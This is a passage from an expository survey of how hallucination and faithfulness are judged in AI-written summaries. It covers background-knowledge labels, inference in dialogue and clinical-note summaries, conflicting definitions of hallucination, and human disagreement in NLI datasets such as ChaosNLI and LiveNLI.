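The verdict on Out-Dependent sentences can change a model's score greatly. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful, meaning Fabricated or Contradicting, and another 16% were Not Sure. If a grader counts the Not Sure sentences as errors, GPT-5's error rate rises to about 22%. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one of them cannot tell how much of the difference between two models comes from fabrication and how much from background knowledge.

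### Where the definitions leave room for judgment

The VeriGray labels separate knowledge of the language, which the reader may always use, from knowledge of the world, which produces a different label. Among golf fans, "green jacket" is close to being a word for the Masters title. If a dictionary listed that sense, the document alone would arguably support the sentence about Nicklaus. BSE is a similar case because the abbreviation is both a piece of vocabulary and the name of a particular disease. Zaenen and colleagues, who wanted to test language separately from world knowledge, called the separation "in any case artificial". They also thought such a test could not exclude knowledge of the calendar, which claims B and C require.

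Allowing pragmatics causes another problem for claim E, that staff had not been told before 1 May. E is a conversational implicature, so it should be supported if a reader may add pragmatic knowledge to the document. But the definitions also require the document to imply the sentence *logically*, and the news item does not logically imply E.

One of Ding and colleagues' verdicts suggests that they would not let a reader assume that a source is complete. A source reports that a factory had another explosion in July 2013, and a summary calls it the last one. Ding and colleagues label the summary Out-Dependent, because a reader needs other information to know whether there was a later explosion. A reader who assumed that the source was complete could have accepted the summary. RTE annotators sometimes did make that assumption, which LoBue and Yates list as "omniscience". In their example, the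 source reports that a man pleaded guilty to fraud and making a false report, and the official answer was that this contradicts the claim that he was accused of robbery. That answer is correct only if the source mentions every charge.

Ding and colleagues also let a summary state the content of a quotation as fact if the document gives a clear source for it. Zaenen and colleagues trusted the author of a text, but not the people the author quotes. A grader following the first rule would accept some claims that a grader following the second would reject, even if both had the same background knowledge.

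The web search creates a different problem, because two students can find facts on Bing that readers don't know. A fact on one reliable but obscure page counts as much as the location of Paris. Suppose a local newspaper's website had reported that the Leeds clinic closed because it was losing money. Claim G would then be Out-Dependent, and without that page it would be Fabricated, even though the source news item is the same in both cases and contains nothing about the clinic's finances. The model might have guessed correctly without ever seeing the page.

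NIST's rule would help with this. The sentence about Nicklaus needs both the news story and the fact about the jacket, but the newspaper page would establish claim G without the news item. The definition of Out-Dependent treats the two cases alike because it only requires that the source and outside knowledge together imply the sentence. A developer who wants to accept Out-Dependent sentences could add the condition that outside knowledge alone must not imply them.

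Finally, the definition of Out-Dependent relies on the assumption that the source and outside knowledge agree. If they conflict, together they logically imply everything, as any contradiction does. Every sentence that the source neither implies nor contradicts would then be Out-Dependent, including inventions. Ding and colleagues removed documents that contradicted themselves, but a developer cannot remove every source that contains an error.

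Automatic graders also have trouble with the new label. Ding and colleagues gave GPT-5 and several other models the definitions, but the models missed most of the Out-Dependent sentences, usually classing them as faithful. Ding and colleagues suggest that the models probably did not detect when they were using knowledge from memory. When GPT-5 could search the web pages that the annotators had saved, the sentences it labelled Out-Dependent were more often correctly labelled, but it did not find more of them. A model that has learned about the green jacket in training may therefore accept the sentence about Nicklaus even if the developer intended a strict standard.

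### True statements that the source does not support

Some of what models add from outside the source is correct. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021), Cao, Dong and Cheung checked 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 summaries of BBC articles. The summaries were generated by BART, a summarisation model of the time. They checked each item against the article first and then, if necessary, against Wikipedia or Google. The article supported 1,921 of the items. Another 441 were absent from the article but true, and 421 were absent and either false or impossible to confirm. The other 55 misused something that was in the article. So about half of the additions were true, and the real share may have been higher, because Cao and colleagues counted unconfirmed items as false.

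Earlier systems did far worse in the study by Maynez and colleagues, but the two results are hard to compare because Cao and colleagues studied a newer model and counted only names and similar items. Both studies are also old now, and current models have far more background knowledge.

An article about asylum seekers mentions only "Mr Juncker", but BART's summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The addition is correct and helps readers who don't recognise the surname. Cao and colleagues argue that a grader should not treat it the same way as a false addition. They built a classifier to tell the two apart. It compares how probable an item, such as a name, is given only the rest of the summary with how probable it is given the article as well, and it also checks whether the item appears in the article. The classifier was right about whether an item was true 91%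 of the time, compared with 81% for the last check alone.

### Whether to allow outside knowledge

The main reason to forbid outside knowledge is that readers want to be able to check an answer. In *When is a Hallucination Not a Hallucination?*, Tay (2025) considers a system that retrieves a passage about the Eiffel Tower's height and completion date, then answers that the tower is in Paris. The answer is true, but a reader who opens the cited passage will not find it there. For academic work, Tay prefers answers that stick to their sources, even if a source is wrong. He mentions a user of a research tool who received a false statement from a paper's abstract but was not unhappy, because the user could trace the mistake.

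RAGTruth, a collection of model answers with labelled errors, counts information missing from the source as hallucination even if it may be true, according to a passage quoted by Tay. One example is a statement that a restaurant takes credit cards. RAGTruth marks these cases "implicit_true" so that other researchers can separate them.

Outside knowledge may also conflict with the source or be out of date. Tay tested several systems on a single sentence that gave Lee Kuan Yew's term as prime minister of Singapore as 1959 to 1995. Lee left office in 1990. If a user asks when Lee's term ended, a grader who checks only the source should accept 1995, and one who relies on outside knowledge should accept 1990. A grader who allows both kinds of support needs a rule for choosing between them. Juncker's title is an example of outdated knowledge. He stopped being Commission President in 2019, so a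 model that added the title to a summary of a newer article would mislead readers.

One argument for allowing outside knowledge is that readers may need it. Maynez and colleagues point out that a good summary takes its audience into account, and an audience may need to be told who Mr Juncker is. Human writers often add such background. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators grade summaries taken from journalists' own highlights of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. Of the summaries the annotators could understand, the articles fully supported only 54%, compared with 99% for a system that copied sentences from the article. One unsupported summary said the football club Blackpool was at the bottom of its league, which the article didn't mention. Rashkin and colleagues suggest that the journalist may have expected sports readers to know the standings.

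A complete ban on background knowledge is also impossible to follow. Tay gave NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about uploaded documents, a version of the Lee sentence in which he became prime minister on 1 January 1959. He then asked whether Lee was born after 2 January 1959. The answer must be no, and the only background knowledge required is that people are born before they take office. A grader who excluded even that would be useless. NotebookLM, the most faithful system in Tay's other tests, failed the question in early 2025, while GPT-4o, which had drawn an unjustified conclusion in one of those tests, got it right.

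Even graders with strict instructions therefore have to allow some background knowledge. Zhang and colleagues told their grading model to reject any sentence containing information not in the source, and to reject when in doubt, but to accept what the source "trivially" entails. They did not define "trivially". It probably covers the inference that a person was born before taking office, and it may or may not cover the fact that Leeds is in England. What seems trivial also varies with expertise, as Tay notes, so a doctor may accept a step in a medical answer that other readers cannot follow.

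Rashkin and colleagues let the users of their test decide where to draw the line, and that decision should depend on what the answer is for. Developers of a tool for searching the research literature have good reason to count Out-Dependent sentences as errors. In a news summary, true background like Juncker's title is usually worth including, provided that the grader checks it. A developer can also ask the model to cite a second source for anything it adds. The AIS definition permits this because an answer may rest on several passages, so citing a page about the Masters would change the sentence about Nicklaus from Out-Dependent to supported. But some knowledge, such as the fact that prime ministers are born before they take office, needs no citation, and the developer still has to decide what falls into that category.

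## Plausible inference and fabrication

A reader can check claim D, that a clinic in England closed, by looking up where Leeds is. Readers can't look up claim F, that the closure surprised staff, because only the staff know whether they expected it. Under the VeriGray definitions, F would be classed as Fabricated, and so would claim G, that the clinic closed because it was losing money. Most readers would still see F as a reasonable guess and G as an invention, but a grader would need a basis for treating them differently.

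### Circumstantial inference in summaries of conversations

In one test conversation, Greg tells Betsy that he has to work late and asks her to pick up Johnny. Betsy replies that she has to work late too, and that Tuesdays are his days at the kindergarten. GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son". He probably is, but neither speaker says so, and he could be Betsy's child from an earlier marriage or a nephew who lives with them. Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, call this a *circumstantial inference*, an inference supported by circumstantial but not direct evidence in the conversation.

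They explain it with a principle from the philosopher Paul Grice, that cooperative speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Johnny's parents, for example, do not tell each other that he is their son, because both already know. When a reporter doesn't mention an earlier announcement, as in claim E, that suggests there was none, but people in a private conversation often leave something out because they both know it. A grader therefore has to consider who the source was meant for before concluding anything from what it leaves out.

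To find out how common these inferences are, Ferracane and colleagues had GPT-4 and a smaller model, Alpaca-13B, summarise everyday conversations, including chats written by linguists and spoken dialogues. Two fact-checkers with a background in linguistics marked every passage that misrepresented the conversation or added something it didn't support, except for common knowledge and logical inferences. Their markings overlapped fairly well, with an F1 score of 67%. A linguist on the research team then sorted the marked passages by type. About 38% of the errors in the two models' summaries were circumstantial inferences, compared with 1% in summaries by BART, the older model that Cao and colleagues also studied.

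These figures are shares of errors, so a drop in other kinds of errors among the newer models could explain part of the rise, but not all of it. If BART made 100 errors and one was circumstantial, the other 99 would have to fall to fewer than two for that one to make up 38% of the total. But about 23% of GPT-4's summaries still contained an error, and Alpaca had more faulty summaries than BART.

A more serious problem is that other teams had marked the errors in BART's summaries for earlier benchmarks. If their annotators let claims like "their son" pass, the 1% is too low. The sorting also depended on one person, and it is not always easy. In another conversation, Peyton asks Cameron to bring a video game, Cameron's reply begins with "Honey", and the summary says that Peyton is Cameron's daughter. Ferracane and colleagues find this plausible, and the video game does suggest a child. But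 Greg also calls Betsy "honey", and nobody would conclude that she is his daughter.

The GPT-4 version in the study dates from June 2023. For *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) had annotators check 192 summaries by a newer model, Llama 3.3, of conversations between people and an AI assistant. About 70% of the summaries contained at least one hallucination under the paper's strict definition, which includes explanations that the summary adds. The paper's example is a summary in which someone asks for a steak recipe, "probably because they were hungry". This counts as an error despite the word "probably". Added explanations tended to come at the end of a summary. Models were still adding them after GPT-4, but the 70% covers many kinds of error and can't be compared with the 38%. Llama 3.3 is from 2024, so neither study shows how often the leading models of late 2026 add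 explanations.

### Clinical notes

Ferracane and colleagues think that circumstantial inferences may be reasonable in everyday conversation, but that concluding a patient has diabetes because the doctor discussed blood sugar is more serious. Two of the three work at Abridge, which makes *ambient scribes*, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. These notes usually follow the SOAP format, with sections for what the patient reports (subjective), what the doctor finds (objective), the assessment and the plan. Doctors expect the assessment to contain a diagnosis, so the note has to do more than repeat the conversation.

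Researchers at Augnito, another company that sells software for clinical documentation, argue that literal graders mistake this reasoning for hallucination. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, sort the claims in a note into five tiers:

| Tier | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct statement | The patient reports a headache, and the note records a headache | Supported |
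| 2. Rewording | Pain after every meal becomes "postprandial pain"; the brand name Glucophage becomes metformin | Supported |
| 3. Inference | Burning pain in the upper abdomen and use of antacids become "likely" peptic ulcer disease | Supported |
| 4. Speculated overreach | The patient reports no family history, and the note records a family history of diabetes | Hallucinated |
| 5. Contradiction | The patient denies drinking, and the note records something alcohol-related | Hallucinated |

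Vachhani and colleagues had a language model write notes from 100 anonymised transcripts, and a grading model checked the notes under two sets of instructions. Under the literal instructions, the grader rejected any claim that nobody had directly stated. Under the lenient ones, it accepted whatever a trained clinician would reasonably infer, looked up terms in medical databases, and used "hallucinated" only as a last resort. The mean hallucination rate was 35.2% under the literal instructions and 9.1% under the lenient ones. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%. The researchers conclude that most of what the grader flagged under the literal instructions was an artefact of the evaluation.

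Augnito benefits if people believe the true error rate of such notes is low, so the evidence should be checked carefully. The human figure is the main support for the lenient grader, but the paper doesn't report the number of annotators, their instructions or how well they agreed. It credits one doctor with verifying the notes.

Similar averages also do not show that the grader and the annotators rejected the same claims. Suppose a set of notes contains 100 claims, the annotators reject 10, and the grader rejects 9 different ones. Their rejection rates would be 10% and 9%, and they would agree on 81 claims. By chance alone they would agree on about 83, so kappa would be slightly below zero. Comparing verdicts on individual claims would show whether the grader and the annotators rejected the same ones, but Vachhani and colleagues report no such comparison.

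Part of the drop from 35% to 9% comes from differences in wording rather than inference. The paper lists claims about one patient with stomach pain, and the two versions disagree on ten of them. Five of the ten only change the wording, such as "emesis" for vomiting or the generic name of a blood-pressure drug for its brand name. A grader who rejects those is too literal by almost any definition of entailment, and could accept them without also accepting a diagnosis that nobody mentioned.

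The example for tier 4 also belongs in tier 5, because a family history of diabetes contradicts the patient's report of no family history. An overreaching claim would have some evidence, but not enough. The paper instead describes tier 4 as claims with no basis for inference, which leaves no tier for a claim with weak support. A grader could reasonably put F in tier 3 or tier 4.

Vachhani and colleagues write that the lenient grader is still strict about real fabrications. Their evidence from the patient with stomach pain is that both versions of the grader rejected two claims, a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides. Neither claim appears in the patient's note as printed in the paper. The note does contain other details that the conversation doesn't support. It gives him "a 15 pack-year history" of smoking, which would mean a pack a day for 15 years, but he mentioned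 only how many years he had smoked. It also gives his age as 54, which isn't in the transcript but may have come from his chart. The lenient grader accepted "alert, in no acute distress" partly because his vital signs were normal, although nobody in the transcript measures them.

Other research has found that graders reject some good clinical writing, which supports part of Augnito's complaint. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) compares a grading model with clinicians' labels sentence by sentence. After reviewers resolved the disagreements, about 57% of the sentences the model flagged did contain a hallucination. Most of the 75 remaining false alarms were accepted ways of summarising a consultation, such as the convention for recording a normal examination.

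Some clinical researchers choose the opposite standard. The grading instructions in *AgenticSum* (2026) reject any statement that requires inference, clinical reasoning or prior medical knowledge. Under that rule, every tier 3 claim is an error. Choices like this help explain why hallucination rates reported for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies. *Beyond human ears*, a review of the risks of AI scribes, also attributes much of the variation to how narrowly each study defines hallucination.

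Plausible inferences can be dangerous in medicine. *Quality, readability, and information fidelity* compares cancer-drug consent documents written by language models with those written by physicians. The main concern it raises about the models is that they present medically plausible inferences as established facts about the patient. The lenient Augnito grader might accept many of these inferences, because its criterion is whether an inference is medically reasonable.

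### Where definitions of hallucination conflict

The existing definitions of hallucination do not settle whether to accept such inferences, and they disagree about simpler cases too. Van Deemter imagines a program that describes a restaurant from a database record, which lists it as Italian and cheap. He applies three published schemes to the program's possible outputs, one by Dušek and Kasner, one by Ji and colleagues and one by Thomson and Reiter:

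| Output | Dušek and Kasner | Ji and colleagues | Thomson and Reiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| An affordable vegetarian Italian restaurant | Hallucination | Extrinsic hallucination | Wrong word |
| A vegetarian restaurant | Hallucination and omission | Extrinsic hallucination | Wrong word |
| An affordable Norwegian restaurant | Hallucination and omission | Intrinsic hallucination | No category |

Dušek and Kasner call any output that doesn't follow from the record a hallucination, so they can't distinguish an addition (vegetarian) from a contradiction (Norwegian). Ji and colleagues can distinguish them, but their scheme ignores omissions and treats the first two outputs alike. Van Deemter proposes a synthesis based on whether the record implies the output, whether the output implies the record, and whether the two contradict each other. This gives each of the three outputs its own category.

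It does not separate F from G, however. Neither claim follows from the Leeds item, contradicts it or implies it, so both are logically independent of it. "The cat is on the mat" would also be independent of it, as van Deemter points out about his own example. His scheme shows that an output adds information, but not how much it adds or how likely the addition is, so it does not answer his question about additions that readers could infer with high probability.

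Accepting only what strictly follows from the source would not make answers safe either, because a true statement can mislead. Van Deemter gives the example of a man who boasts about his permanent job without mentioning that the company is almost bankrupt. Listeners conclude that his job is secure, although he never said so. Logicians who study deception call this a *half-truth*. If the Leeds item had the fourth sentence discussed earlier, in which managers first told staff about the closure in March, an answer could mislead in the same way. "Staff were told on 1 May and the clinic closed on 3 May" would repeat the source almost word for word. A strict grader would accept it, but most readers would wrongly conclude that staff had two days' notice.

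### Four criteria for the line

Entailment alone is not enough, so a grader could ask how probable a claim is, whether other explanations remain possible, whether the author is committed to it, or how serious an error would be. The table applies these questions to F, G and the diagnosis in the Augnito example. The patient had burning stomach pain and had taken ibuprofen daily for six months. The doctor stopped the ibuprofen, prescribed a drug to protect the stomach and ordered a test for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that can cause ulcers. The note's assessment begins "Peptic ulcer disease".

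| Criterion | F. Staff were surprised | G. The clinic was losing money | The patient has a peptic ulcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Probably high | Depends on why clinics usually close | Depends on how often such patients have ulcers |
| Rival explanations | Rumours or an earlier warning | Many, such as a lost lease or a shortage of doctors | Reflux, or irritation without an ulcer |
| Author's commitment | None | None | Only to ulcers being worth investigating |
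| Cost of an error | Usually low | Possibly high for the owner | Possibly high for the patient |

**Probability.** *Uncertain Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) measured how probable people find the claims in SNLI, a large NLI dataset. For about 61,600 pairs of sentences, crowdworkers used a slider to rate how likely the second was, given the first. On average they gave entailments 93%, neutral pairs 43% and contradictions 2%, but their ratings of neutral pairs varied widely. Given "A man is singing into a microphone", they put the chance that he is performing a song at 95%, and the chance that he is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium at 0.6%. Both pairs are labelled "neutral", as F and G would be.

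Probability can therefore separate claims that the NLI labels combine, but it can also rank a neutral claim above an entailed one. Raters gave a probability of 78% to the claim that a boy who hits a ball with a bat is playing in a baseball game, which SNLI labels as entailed. They gave 91% to the claim that two girls on an amusement park ride are screaming, which SNLI labels as neutral. A grader with a threshold of 80% would reject the first claim and accept the second. If the ratings are accurate and a model added details like the screaming to its summaries, about one in eleven of those details would be wrong, and nothing in the source would help readers notice.

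The ratings may not be very accurate. Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato (2023), in *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another*, object that each score averages only two or three people's ratings, so 50% could mean that everyone was unsure or that one person was certain the claim was true and another was certain it was false. Scores for neutral pairs cluster both at zero and in the middle of the slider, so they also suspect that raters did not know where to put a claim with no support. In one pair, the source describes a woman sitting on a ledge and the claim is that a man sits on a ledge. Four of five SNLI annotators had labelled the pair a contradiction, yet its average probability was 88%.

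Even with perfect ratings, a claim can be probable without support from the source, as in the raffle example. Chen and colleagues quote an older definition by Glickman and others, meant to avoid this problem, under which the source must *raise* the probability of the claim. F passes that test, but G also passes to some extent, because a clinic that has closed is more likely to have been losing money than one that is still open. The raffle claim passes as well, since John could not have lost without entering. A grader can reject a claim for being improbable but needs more than a high probability to accept one.

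**Rival explanations.** G looks like an invention because the news item offers no reason to prefer money over a dozen other causes. A real example appears in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which tested summaries of simulated patient records. An AI summary mentioned a decision to increase a patient's diabetes medication because the diabetes was getting worse. That is a common reason for a higher dose, but the reason in the record was that the patient had tolerated the lower dose. Nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would have shown whether the diabetes was worse.

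Annotators also seem to look for rival explanations without being told to. In *FECT*, Shin, Matharu and colleagues (2025) studied claims that a product of their employer, Cresta, makes about customer service calls. One claim was that a customer chose an insurance plan for its comprehensive coverage. Some annotators accepted it because the customer was happy with the coverage. Others thought the customer had probably changed plans because of a move, which also came up in the call. Annotators also disagreed over whether a customer who was "concerned" about a missing card was frustrated. Detailed instructions raised agreement (kappa) from 0.28 to 0.58, and it reached 0.82 only after the team removed the claims that people could reasonably judge either way. Most of the removed claims were about causes, like G, or feelings, like F.

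A grader can apply this criterion by trying to think of a sentence that would weaken the claim if added to the source. *Thinking Like a Skeptic* (2020) turned this exercise into a dataset, and models trained on it could write a sentence that weakened or strengthened a given inference up to 68% of the time. The sentence might be "Rumours had been going round for weeks" for F and "The landlord had ended the lease" for G. F holds unless something unusual happened, whereas ordinary alternatives to G are plausible from the start.

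The criterion's weakness is that a determined sceptic can always find a rival. Claim C, that staff had two days' notice, would fail if an unmentioned warning in March counted against it. The grader therefore has to count only rivals that the source or ordinary experience gives some reason to take seriously, and people will disagree about which those are. They may disagree less when they share professional training. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), two psychiatrists read case notes in up to five parts and marked the first part at which they knew enough for a diagnosis. When both thought a case contained enough information, they chose the same part 94% of the time. They disagreed more about the exact diagnosis than about the family of disorders it belonged to, so a broader claim may be easier to support.

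The patient's stomach pain clearly has possible causes other than an ulcer. The note also lists reflux, and the doctor ordered tests. The source supports saying that an ulcer is possible, and perhaps that it is likely, as in the tier 3 example. It does not support the unqualified diagnosis in the printed note.

**The author's commitment** is the strictest of the four criteria. The reporter is not committed to F or G, so a grader applying this criterion would reject both. That is too strict for a summary in the model's own voice, where readers may not mind a sensible inference. The criterion is more useful when the answer credits a statement to someone, as the "according to" test does.

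Readers of a clinical note attribute its contents to the doctor who signs it. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, Memon, Brand and colleagues (2026) report on a trial run by hospital staff on Australia's Gold Coast, where 47% of the 43 clinicians who answered a survey had seen hallucinations in the scribe's notes. One complained that the tool "jumped to conclusions that were not my own". The conclusions might have been medically reasonable, but the doctor had not reached them. The Augnito note has the same problem. Its plan includes a referral to a specialist and an endoscopy if the symptoms persist, although the doctor mentioned neither. The lenient grader accepted the referral because medical guidelines recommend it, but that is not evidence that this doctor intends to make one.

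One argument for letting a scribe suggest diagnoses is that a doctor can correct the draft before signing it. That depends on doctors reading the drafts carefully, and one interviewee on the Gold Coast doubted that busy colleagues would.

**The cost of an error.** Ramnath and colleagues apply this criterion to summaries that report what a speaker said as if it were true. They consider this acceptable when little is at stake, but not in a conversation between a bank and its client. A simple calculation shows how cost could affect the verdict. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, *A* the harm from accepting it if it is false, and *R* the harm from rejecting it if it is true. Accepting the claim does less harm on average when (1 − *p*)*A* is smaller than *pR*, or in other words when

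*p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*).

If accepting a false claim is as bad as leaving out a true one, a claim only has to be more likely true than false. If accepting a false diagnosis is nine times as bad as leaving out a true one, the diagnosis has to be more than 90% likely.

Some errors do much more harm than others, even within clinical notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes. They found hallucinations in 1.47% (about 191 sentences) and considered 44% of those (about 84) serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. Rejecting a good inference can also do harm. The Augnito note adds that any treatment for *H. pylori* should avoid penicillin. The doctor never said this, but the patient is allergic to penicillin, so a grader who had the sentence removed would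 take out a useful warning.

The harm an error would do cannot be the only criterion, because harmless details can also be fabricated. If a summary added that the Leeds clinic had a blue door, nobody would suffer, but the source would give no reason to believe it. It makes more sense to look first for plausible alternatives to the inference, and then to decide how much doubt is acceptable based on the harm an error would do. Under that rule, a grader could accept F in a casual news summary but reject it in a legal dispute over whether staff had proper notice. G would fail in both settings, and the unqualified diagnosis of an ulcer would fail in a medical record.

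## How much people disagree about what a text implies

The "split" verdicts in the opening table for claims D, E and F about the Leeds clinic were guesses, since nobody has put those claims to a large panel. Researchers have done this with thousands of sentence pairs from NLI datasets, and the results give some idea of how often careful readers disagree and why.

### Ratings with one peak or two

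Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and had 50 people rate each pair. Raters moved a slider to show how likely the second sentence was, assuming the first was true. The slider ran from "definitely not true" on the left to "definitely true" on the right, and the middle meant that the first sentence left the question open. Raters saw no numbers, but the software recorded a value between −50 and 50. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski dropped raters whose answers rarely matched anyone else's or who had rated too few pairs, which left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. They also rescaled each person's ratings, because some people use the ends of a slider more than others.

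If each pair has one true answer and raters miss it by varying amounts, their ratings should form a single bell curve around that answer. If raters fall into camps, the ratings should have two or more peaks. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted both kinds of curve to all but ten of the ratings for each pair, then checked which curve better predicted those ten. They held ten back because adding peaks nearly always improves the fit to the ratings used for fitting. One peak was enough for most pairs. For about 20% of pairs, the fitted curve had a second peak with more than a fifth of the total weight, and where the two curves differed, the one with more peaks usually predicted better. Few pairs had more than two large peaks.

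For one of the pairs with two-peaked ratings, the answer depended on whether swatting something always involves force. Some raters thought it did and others did not, so an average rating would not match either group's view.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether people disagree because they see the sentences out of context, and found that disagreement increased with context. They showed raters 300 pairs of related words alone, in a sentence and in a full paragraph, and the variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. The advantage of the many-peaked curve also grew, from 0.11 for single words to about 0.21 for both sentences and paragraphs. Long texts are tiring, which could explain some of the increase in variance, but tired raters should produce scattered ratings and not a second peak. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this part of the study exploratory.

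### One hundred labels per item

In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 labels for each item, using the usual three (entailment, neutral and contradiction). Their dataset, ChaosNLI, covers 3,113 pairs from two large NLI datasets, SNLI and MNLI, and 1,532 items from a related task. They chose SNLI and MNLI pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. More than 1,600 people labelled the SNLI pairs and more than 1,700 the MNLI pairs. Each annotator first had to pass a test on easy items, and about one in ten of the later items was a hidden check.

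The new majority differed from the old label for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. In one pair, a woman is sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the claim is that she is listening to music. Three of the original five annotators chose entailment, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral. Five votes are too few to label a disputed pair reliably. If 60% of all readers would choose neutral and 40% entailment, a majority of five random readers would still choose entailment about 32% of the time.

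A majority label also hides the size of the majority. The usual measure of this is *entropy*. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of annotators who chose label *i*, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub>,

which is 0 when everyone agrees and about 1.58 when the three labels are equally common. The headphones pair got 93 votes for neutral and 7 for entailment. Another ChaosNLI pair, which Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, uses as an example, has the source "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful" and the claim that some of them are very unhelpful. It got 25 votes for entailment, 49 for neutral and 26 for contradiction.

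| Pair | Majority | Calculation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones | Neutral | 0.93 × 0.10 + 0.07 × 3.84 | 0.37 bits |
| Tourist offices | Neutral | 0.25 × 2.00 + 0.49 × 1.03 + 0.26 × 1.94 | 1.51 bits |

These two pairs look the same in a dataset that keeps only the majority label, but two annotators picked at random would agree about 87% of the time on the first and only about 36% on the second.

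The NLI models of 2020 were around 90% accurate on the items with the most human agreement and about 50% accurate on those with the least. The majority labels were largely reproducible. When a separate panel of 100 people relabelled a sample of the items, they reached the same majority on 94% of the SNLI pairs and 86% of the MNLI pairs. Still, when people split 51 to 49, a model that picks the minority label has hardly made a mistake. The accuracy reported for a grading model therefore depends heavily on how many disputed claims are in the test set.

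### What readers disagree about

Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, examined 450 ChaosNLI items and 60 other MNLI items and sorted the likely causes of disagreement into ten categories. Five are uncertainties in what the sentences mean, three are gaps in the annotation guidelines, and two are habits of annotators. The table gives examples, some shortened, of eight categories, with the number of people out of 100 who chose entailment, neutral and contradiction.

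| Cause | Source | Claim | E / N / C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word meaning | Technological advances generally come in waves | Advances in electronics come in waves | 82 / 17 / 1 |
| Implicature | A park got Corbett's name after India became independent | The park used to be named after Corbett | 36 / 34 / 30 |
| Presupposition | What changed? | Nothing changed | 4 / 76 / 20 |
| Probable inference | A speaker calls something absurd, and Sir James nods | Sir James thinks it's absurd | 63 / 35 / 2 |
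| Coreference | Jahangir's wife built this for her father, a Mughal Prime Minister | Jahangir served as Mughal Prime Minister | 24 / 45 / 31 |
| Time | Co-requesters cannot restrict the timing of a product's release after it is issued | They cannot restrict the timing of the release | 90 / 8 / 2 |
| Small addition | 58 percent of the company's beds lie empty | 58% of its beds are empty, said the report | 97 / 3 / 0 |
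| Shared wording | In the mouths of the white townsfolk, it sounds convincing | White townsfolk think it sounds convincing | 68 / 27 / 5 |

The other two categories are garbled sentences and claims in the form of questions, which are neither true nor false. An item can belong to several categories. The park example is also a case of unclear time, because "used to" suggests that the name has since changed, but the claim was true at some point whether or not it did.

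Probable inferences were the most common cause of disagreement. In the first round of 400 items, they were the only cause in 29% of the items for which Jiang and de Marneffe could find a cause. Word meaning alone accounted for 17%, and coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing) and small additions for about 12% each. Claim F, that the closure took staff by surprise, is a probable inference like the one about Sir James. Claim E, that staff had not been told before 1 May, is an implicature. The categories came from two linguists reading the items, so they are hypotheses about what annotators were thinking.

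In the "small addition" row, 97 of 100 people accepted a claim that added "said the report", although the source mentions no report. They probably accepted it because the phrase comes at the end of the sentence and is not the main point. Jiang and de Marneffe warn that a summary with such an addition would be inaccurate. People are more careful when the addition affects the main statement. When a claim added "all year round" to a sentence about hiring windsurfing equipment, only 7 accepted it. A grader trained on these NLI labels could learn to accept invented attributions, and the high agreement among annotators would make the labels look reliable.

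Jiang and de Marneffe also point out that the same split can arise in two ways. The 63 votes for Sir James could mean that everyone thinks he probably agrees, and people differ only on whether "probably" is enough for entailment. In the product release example, people may instead have different times in mind, and the claim certainly follows if it is about the period after the release. Probability ratings like those that Chen, Jiang and colleagues collected for SNLI make sense for the first kind of split. For the second, an average rating would combine answers to two different questions.

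### The same label for different reasons

In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) asked annotators to explain every label they chose. Their dataset, LiveNLI, has 122 MNLI items, each with at least ten responses from a pool of 48 people. Annotators could choose more than one label but chose only one in 83% of responses, so most of the variation came from differences between people rather than from individuals who were torn between labels.

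The explanations largely confirmed the earlier categories and added a broader one, for disagreements about a sentence's main point. They also showed that people can choose the same label for different reasons, which happened in 16 of the 122 items. In one source, a speaker is sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the claim is "I'm so sick of summer." One person chose contradiction because the speaker was talking about winter, not summer. Another chose it because someone who hates dead plants probably loves summer.

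Jiang and colleagues included 12 items on which all five MNLI annotators agreed, intending to catch careless workers. People disagreed about those too, and gave sensible reasons. One source says that some wax models are on display in a museum, and the claim is that thousands of people come to see them. Neutral got 73% of the weight, but 23% went to entailment, partly because museums usually attract many visitors. The wording of the question may have contributed to the disagreement, since LiveNLI asked whether a claim was "most likely to be true", while ChaosNLI defined entailment as "definitely correct".

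Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, sorted the explanations in LiveNLI and a similar dataset, VariErr, into eight kinds of reasoning, including the meaning of words, the absence of any mention in the source, and inference from world knowledge. They compared four annotators from each dataset. Even when all four chose the same label, 38% of the pairs of explanations in LiveNLI and 24% in VariErr relied on different kinds of reasoning. Annotators who reasoned in the same way usually chose the same label.

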